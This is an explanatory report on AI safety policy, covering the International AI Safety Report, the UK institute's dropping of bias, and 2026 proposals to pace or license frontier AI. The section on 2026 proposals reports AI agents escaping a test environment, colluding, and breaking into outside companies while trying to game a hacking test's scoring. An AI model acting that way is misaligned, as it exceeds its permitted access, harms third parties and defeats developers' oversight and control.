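Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in January 2025 and was the work of 96 experts. The second followed in February 2026. Both editions assess general-purpose AI without recommending specific policies.

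The table compares the risks that have their own section in each edition. "Systemic" here refers to risks from the wide use of AI across society. The EU's AI Act defines the term differently.

| Group | In both editions | Only in 2025 | Only in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | None | None |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output; loss of control | Bias | None |
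| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs | Global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Human autonomy |

The 2026 edition covers eight risks, down from 13 in the 2025 edition. Its chapter on risk management drops the section on technical methods for privacy and adds one on helping society absorb shocks, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

Bengio and colleagues chose the shorter list after "extensive consultation", to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They add that the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act early or wait for better data is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest".

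This is a reason to study what scientists understand least, which may not be what does the most harm. The 2026 contents page is therefore not a list of the most important risks. "Emerging" does not mean "catastrophic" either, since the edition still covers scams, intimate images made without consent and the effects of AI on jobs. Its new section on human autonomy discusses companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness.

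The criterion is also hard to apply consistently. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams as well documented but still include them because systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. The same argument could apply to bias in the newest models. The EU Code of Practice's drafters made a similar argument about advanced capabilities when they took discrimination off their main list.

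The six topics that lost their sections had filled about 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks in 2025. The sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control also shrank, from 26 pages to 22. But their share of the pages on individual risks rose from 30% to 43%, because that part of the report was now only 51 pages long.

### Scenarios instead of a single estimate

The 2026 edition also presents disagreement differently. For the outlook to 2030, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They call all four plausible and assign no probabilities.

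| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | The steady growth in the power of computer chips |
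| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Each scenario comes with an explanation of how it could happen. Progress might stall if larger training runs brought diminishing returns or investors withdrew, and might accelerate if AI systems contributed more and more to AI research.

Bengio and colleagues do give probabilities for one part of this question. In a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", people skilled at predicting events in many fields. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

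Printing both medians is more informative than printing an average of 14%, which might match nobody's view. The conditional estimate is also useful, because officials can watch for the milestone without first deciding which group to believe. They can also revise their view of the scenarios as evidence comes in. The AI Security Institute has since found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. Models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so in that field they have already passed the level the first scenario describes for 2030.

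However, the scenarios and forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and a capable model does not necessarily cause a disaster. Calculating expected harm from them would require further assumptions about misuse, accidents and safeguards.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. He said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

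On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the release.

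In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are consistent with the announcement only if the institute had never done much work on bias. Meyer (2025), in Fortune, describes misinformation and bias as a "partial focus" of the original institute.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was already dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination. He also said that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so loss of control stayed within the remit.

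The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the institute lists impersonation scams among the crimes that AI already supports. Scams are an everyday harm that the single-incident rule in California's SB 53 mostly excludes.

The AI Security Institute's research agenda names six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Its publications since the change reflect this range. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, draws on two years of model testing. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK, one section covers persuasion and emotional dependence. The institute found that what makes models more persuasive also tends to make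 them less accurate, but that in real-world settings AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than people's own internet searches do.

To study emotional dependence, the AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people about their use of AI for companionship and support. It also examined a Reddit community for Character.AI users, where negative posts spiked during service outages and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post there are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so the Reddit study shows that dependence exists but not how common it is.

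The institute therefore still studies a good deal of everyday harm. Discrimination is the clearest omission.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address harms like bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

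Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, was concerned instead that the institute might not be strict enough about security itself. She welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of using advanced models in defence, but warned that superficial checks could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, although the agreement was mainly about using AI in public services and research.

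Birtwistle's question has become harder to answer. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government decided to abolish Kyle's old department and divide up its functions. AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, which now also houses the institute. Anyone who wants to hold the government to Kyle's assurance about bias first has to find out who took over that work.

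### Whether catastrophe displaces everyday harms

Both changes of remit seem to support the older complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

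In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim with three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 participants from the US, Study 2 had 1,500 each from the US and the UK, and Study 3 had 4,800 from the US.

Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

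If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, those headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows the headlines' effect in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
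| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed. In Study 3, participants in every group considered AI both more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm and more likely to cause it.

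The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which rules out a fall that large. Chance may not explain the whole difference, since half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in Study 2 rated only one statement about immediate harms, while participants in Study 3 rated them all.

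The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm a 9, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to trade one priority off against another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the harms, which does force a choice, but they based their main conclusion on the ratings.

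*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats the wider claim about distraction as unresolved. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

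Figures on money are scarce, and those available do not settle the question. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, the British government announced the following:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats
- an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes
- £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs

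The first three add up to £415 million, so the research on jobs would take more than 40 years to cost as much. The comparison is rough because better cyber defences also protect hospitals and companies from ordinary criminals, and medical countermeasures also help in natural outbreaks. Research on jobs is also cheaper than building a laboratory.

Even a very unequal budget would not prove that research on one kind of harm had displaced research on another. A subject's share of the budget can change without any money moving between subjects, just as the share of the International AI Safety Report devoted to its most dangerous topics rose although those sections got shorter. To show displacement, researchers would need to know what a government spent on studying each kind of harm before and after a change of remit, and what it would have spent without the change. Staff numbers by subject would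 also help, because a specialist in discrimination who leaves may be harder to replace than lost funding.

California's laws are some evidence against the general claim that work on catastrophic risk displaces action on everyday harms. In 2025 the governor signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and the companion-chatbot law, which addresses an everyday harm, within weeks of each other. The British case fits the claim better, since the government dropped bias as a focus in the same announcement that put security first. But its new priorities included fraud and child abuse images, so it was choosing security and crime over discrimination, not simply catastrophic risk over everyday harm.

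### What "AI safety" should include

The dispute over remits is partly about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. This definition covers bias and privacy as well as weapons and loss of control, but excludes some ethical questions, such as whether those who use AI to govern have legitimate power, because these are not mainly about preventing harm.

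They compare their definition with a narrower one they find common in practice, which treats AI safety as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. They judge the two definitions by which better explains what existing safety research has in common and which would lead to less harm.

One argument for defining AI safety broadly is that most technical safety research uses current models and does not depend on how severe the harm is. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and methods for examining its internal workings can help with both problems. A definition limited to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of this research.

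If the AI safety field were organised entirely around catastrophe, funders would rank projects by how much they might reduce catastrophic harm from future systems, and governments would consult only experts on that subject. Projects on present harms would automatically lose out, however much good they could do. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation of their current products.

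Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect some readers to worry that a broader field of AI safety would neglect catastrophic risks. They answer that research on these risks would lose its automatic priority but would still get priority whenever it promised to reduce harm the most. They suspect that it often would not. They recommend shared conferences and journals, and say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

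Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison is partly true by definition. Funders with perfect judgement cannot do worse by having more projects to choose from, because they can still pick the ones they would have picked from a shorter list. Real funders have to guess, because whether a project on engineered pathogens has more merit than one on biased hiring depends on probabilities that experts dispute by a factor of ten or more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that work on existing systems is easier to assess. Reviewers who want clear results may therefore favour it even when the less certain project would prevent more harm. Reserving some money for catastrophic risk is one way to guard against that.

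A field can also cover many risks while its individual organisations specialise. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires security-cleared scientists, classified information and close contact with defence agencies, while testing hiring software requires employment data and knowledge of discrimination law. An institute that tried to cover every risk might do neither kind of testing well, and its leaders would find it harder to refuse new tasks. Everyday harms also already have regulators. Britain had authorities for equality and data protection long before it had an AI institute. But perhaps nobody would study a catastrophe that has not happened unless a government assigned the work.

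A regulator that can investigate an employer does not necessarily have the means to test an advanced model. The specialised institute has staff who do this every day, and developers sometimes let it test models before release. The Fairness Innovation Challenge pays for solutions to bias, which is useful but does not replace testing the models that thousands of employers may soon use.

The institute could help fill this gap while keeping its narrow remit. The equality regulator could design paired job applications, identical except for dialect or name, and the institute could run them on each new model it tests. This would need the developer's consent and some staff time, but the institute would not need expertise in discrimination, because the regulator would interpret the results and decide what to investigate.

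## The 2026 proposals to slow or license frontier AI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents acted without human direction while trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill. By early December, members of Congress had made three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, and the head of Anthropic had asked for a legal limit on how quickly AI may be used to improve AI.

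### The break-in and California's lawsuit

METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The reported harm was unauthorised access to other companies' systems. Reports mention no deaths or injuries, so the incident was far below the thresholds in the state laws and in OpenAI's own framework.

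OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The earlier signs will make it hard for OpenAI to call the escape a surprise, but it could still argue that nothing had suggested its models would attack other companies.

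Officials may not have a full record of such incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two others that came to light later, one at the software service RubyGems in May and one at an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it reported the Australian one to the EU's AI Office.

### What the incident shows about larger risks

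Some of the proposals predate the break-in. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested that governments should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two congressmen introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Two days is little time to write a bill, so the incident probably drew attention to ideas already in circulation.

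It did so because part of a hypothetical scenario had now happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster requires three things in the same year: agents escape from their developer (10%), they pursue an aim that could cause mass harm (5%), and nobody stops them in time (10%). The chance of all three is 0.05% a year. Once agents have escaped, an official might raise the first figure to nearly 100%, which raises the total to about 0.5%. In the worked example at the start, testing the largest models was worth its cost if the chance of disaster was above 0.067%, so an incident that does almost no damage can reverse a recommendation.

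An expert who already put the chance of escape at 90% would raise their overall estimate only slightly, from 0.45% to 0.5%. That may be why the incident changed politicians' priorities more than it changed the views of people who had long expected something like it.

The other two steps remain uncertain. The agents had no known wish to hurt anyone. They were also taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what a model would do while answering customers' emails. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, so people could still intervene. But the agents cooperated against the interests of both their developer and outsiders, and researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). One of the investigators wrote on the blog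 Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get", a judgement about future models that the July evidence cannot settle.

### Six proposals compared

The fear behind most of the proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. AI already helps with much of this work. In the extreme case, models would design and train their successors without human intervention or understanding.

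| Proposal | Scenario | Trigger | Power created | Main burden | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Automated AI research outruns oversight | None | None yet; research on tools for slowing down | Public money | Easily |
| Amodei's plan, November | AI builds its successors unaided; misuse | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Block any of the three; impose a wait | Evaluators on site; delay | The wait ends by itself; officials can lift a block |
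| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model reaches the public | Evaluation of an advanced model | Block the model | Outside evaluation | Officials can lift a block |
| MONITOR Act | Developers lose control of colluding agents | Planned release | Refuse approval | Evaluation and delay for every covered model | Officials can reconsider a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | AI research proceeds with too little human oversight | Internal or external deployment | Block models, set standards, limit the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators on site; liability | Officials can relax limits, but liability for past harm remains |
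| Manchester Compact | AI improves itself without human direction | Agreement between governments | None of its own | Small until countries pass laws | Governments can renegotiate |

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is the mildest proposal. Its 1,224 signatories, who work at frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning that no single company or country can slow development alone. Since such tools could take years to build, preparing them is a modest precaution even for someone who doubts they will be needed.

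Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period, and capability thresholds that a model may pass only with matching improvements in safety. The government could, under a defined administrative process, block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

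According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three federal proposals create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would organise evaluations and could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The first version, introduced in July with Republican sponsors, required audits and incident reports in tiers based on the developer's size. It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but the Republican who co-led the first version has not formally joined it.

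Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) describes the danger as developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", which is close to what happened in July.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The regulator could also make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but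 most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed, which would be June 2028 even if Congress had passed it this week.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Andy Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. An international agreement could address the problem of one country slowing down while others carry on, which no federal bill can solve. But common principles leave each government to decide how strictly to apply them.

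Officials can reverse a policy without undoing all of its effects. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored access. The government's intervention was reversible, but customers still lost access for those weeks. Allowing a release can be harder to undo than refusing one, because once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

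### What the bills would do about everyday harms

The proposals focus on very capable models, so most of their measures would do little about everyday harms such as biased hiring. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups said a federal law should at minimum include binding standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. They left further protections for children who use chatbots out of that minimum, listing them among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

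The SAFE draft's liability rule may have the broadest scope. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, with no minimum number of deaths. A break-in like July's would clearly qualify. A biased rating of a job applicant might qualify if a court considered the rating an "action" of the model. Fraud by a criminal who uses a model exactly as planned probably would not.

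Amodei prefers fault-based liability. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, which would leave room for laws such as Colorado's on automated decisions and California's on companion chatbots.

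### How much time a waiting period would gain

Under Amodei's plan, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could sell the model to customers in the meantime, unless the government blocked its release for another reason.

The waiting period would delay progress only modestly, because researchers would keep working with the slightly less capable previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Assuming a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay of about two months for the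 full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both sets of estimates come from the same model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Amodei's September essay suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably need to be longer, since each day of the shorter wait added 2.6 days, which suggests diminishing returns.

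Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes this to pressure from competition and investors. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but the length of the delay doesn't capture the full benefit. Anthropic says the postponement helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

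### Approval before release under two assumptions

Whether the MONITOR Act's main measure is proportionate depends partly on whether AI will soon improve itself with little human direction. This table compares a rule requiring approval before a model is released with a stricter rule that also requires approval before a company uses the model internally. The figures are invented, including the $1 trillion cost of a disaster.

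| | AI soon improves itself | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 4% | 0.4% |
| Expected harm per year | $40 billion | $4 billion |
| Harm prevented by approval before release | One tenth, or $4 billion | Half, or $2 billion |
| Harm prevented by approval before internal use and release | Half, or $20 billion | Half, or $2 billion |

**If AI soon improves itself,** approval before release comes late, because the most dangerous step could be a company using an unreleased model to build the next one. Approval is still suitable for preventing misuse by customers, whose tools would be improving very quickly. If the only aim were to slow self-improvement, approval would fail the test of necessity, because a waiting period would do more and would let customers have the model. If the aim includes preventing misuse, a waiting period cannot replace approval. Nor can a power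 to withdraw a model after release, since serious harm might occur before officials reacted. Approval would then also be balanced, because it would prevent $4 billion of harm at a cost of $3 billion a year.

**If AI does not soon improve itself,** requiring approval is better targeted, because more of the danger comes from what people do with released models. The main obstacle is then showing that approval is necessary. A regulator could instead test each model and let the company release it unless the results were alarming, as the revised FRONTIER Act might allow. If that worked equally well, requiring approval for every model would be unnecessary. An exception could cover models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because a later order could not undo their release. On balance, the $3 billion cost would exceed the $2 billion of harm prevented, though judges might disagree about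 whether it "clearly" outweighed the benefit.

In the table, the danger is ten times greater if AI soon improves itself, but requiring approval before release prevents only twice as much harm. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement therefore has a stronger reason to support the SAFE draft's tests before internal use than a licence at the point of sale.

A licence's burden also depends on what it replaces. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could even burden a company less than such case-by-case intervention. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment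 is too immature, but still prefers that the government make them.

### Regulatory capture, China and the supporters' reply

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping its own regulation to its advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford. Resident evaluators and repeated risk assessments would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of Anthropic's.

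Other critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) analyses a draft bill that the company circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. He finds the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving so much influence to a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

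The leaked draft is the best evidence for the charge of capture, although it suggests a wish to avoid burdens rather than to impose them on rivals. The November plan fits the charge less well. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with an ordinary model would be exempt. A wait that applies when a model advances the frontier also burdens the leading company most. Anthropic would still benefit if the law exempted Anthropic's existing practices and prohibited what its rivals were about to do, so the law's details matter more than the author's motives.

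Supporters can also point to allies that do not sell AI models. Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to the Senate in September, insisting that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards. So they share Karpf's distrust of the industry, and conclude from it that regulation should be stricter.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a different objection in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead if China did not also slow down. Amodei proposes combining the delay with tighter export controls and seeking coordination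 with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development as a first step towards an international deal.

Leicht (2026) raises a more practical problem in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*: nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if they haven't prepared. The employees' letter asks for this preparation, and a government could begin it without accepting Bessent's view of China or Amodei's view of self-improvement.

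## Choosing measures when the likelihood of catastrophe is disputed

A government cannot easily decide whether to license AI developers or ban the publication of model weights without judging how likely a catastrophe is, because critics think such measures could make AI more dangerous.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They want governments to build resilience instead, so that society can absorb shocks and limit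 the damage.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on access would be hard to enforce. Many organisations know how to build capable models, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Restrictions would also create new weaknesses. If a few companies supplied everyone's models, a single flaw could expose thousands of products, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed computers to worms in the 2000s. A government that relied on restrictions would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

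Resilience measures work at the point where an attack would do harm. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe most resilience measures as "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, funding research on risks, hiring technical experts in government, and requiring incident reports. Other measures, such as encouraging open models and competition between developers, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. They doubt that compromise can settle the dispute, since a defence against one danger can worsen another.

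They also reject using probability estimates to settle the dispute. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of similar events, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question. But astronomers were right to take the 2% seriously before then. A risk's being speculative is a good reason to gather evidence quickly, but a poor reason to treat the risk as zero in the meantime.

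### The case for early restrictions

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it safely without aligning it. If these claims are wrong, dangerous capabilities could arrive before hospitals and power companies have strengthened their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions look attractive, and possibly necessary, to someone who expects superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

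The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in May 2026 that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He argued that AI models can develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government powers to stop companies releasing products.

In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. But they argue that restrictions can gain only a few months, because freely available models are at most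 that far behind the best, and that governments should use any time gained to build resilience.

Their alternatives include screening synthetic DNA orders and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. They say resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but taxpayers and hospitals would have to pay instead. They admit that governments have invested too little in it. Under the proportionality test, resilience makes a restriction unnecessary only if it is equally effective, which it cannot be until someone builds the defences.

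### How each side responded to the events of 2026

The original essay assumed that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly hacking skills could improve.

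They still hold that dangers appear gradually. They note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is some evidence for their view, but the sample is biased because it excludes incidents that nobody has noticed, which could count against it.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI safety community mostly saw the break-in as an alignment failure that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed the company's poor precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented the break-in but that controlling more capable agents will require new ones. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they support standards for how AI companies are run.

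In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 donation experiment also casts some doubt on this prediction, since AI increased gifts to charity three times as much as professional canvassers did. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests in the essay because people often give to charity voluntarily. A fairer test would use a request that people have good reason to refuse.

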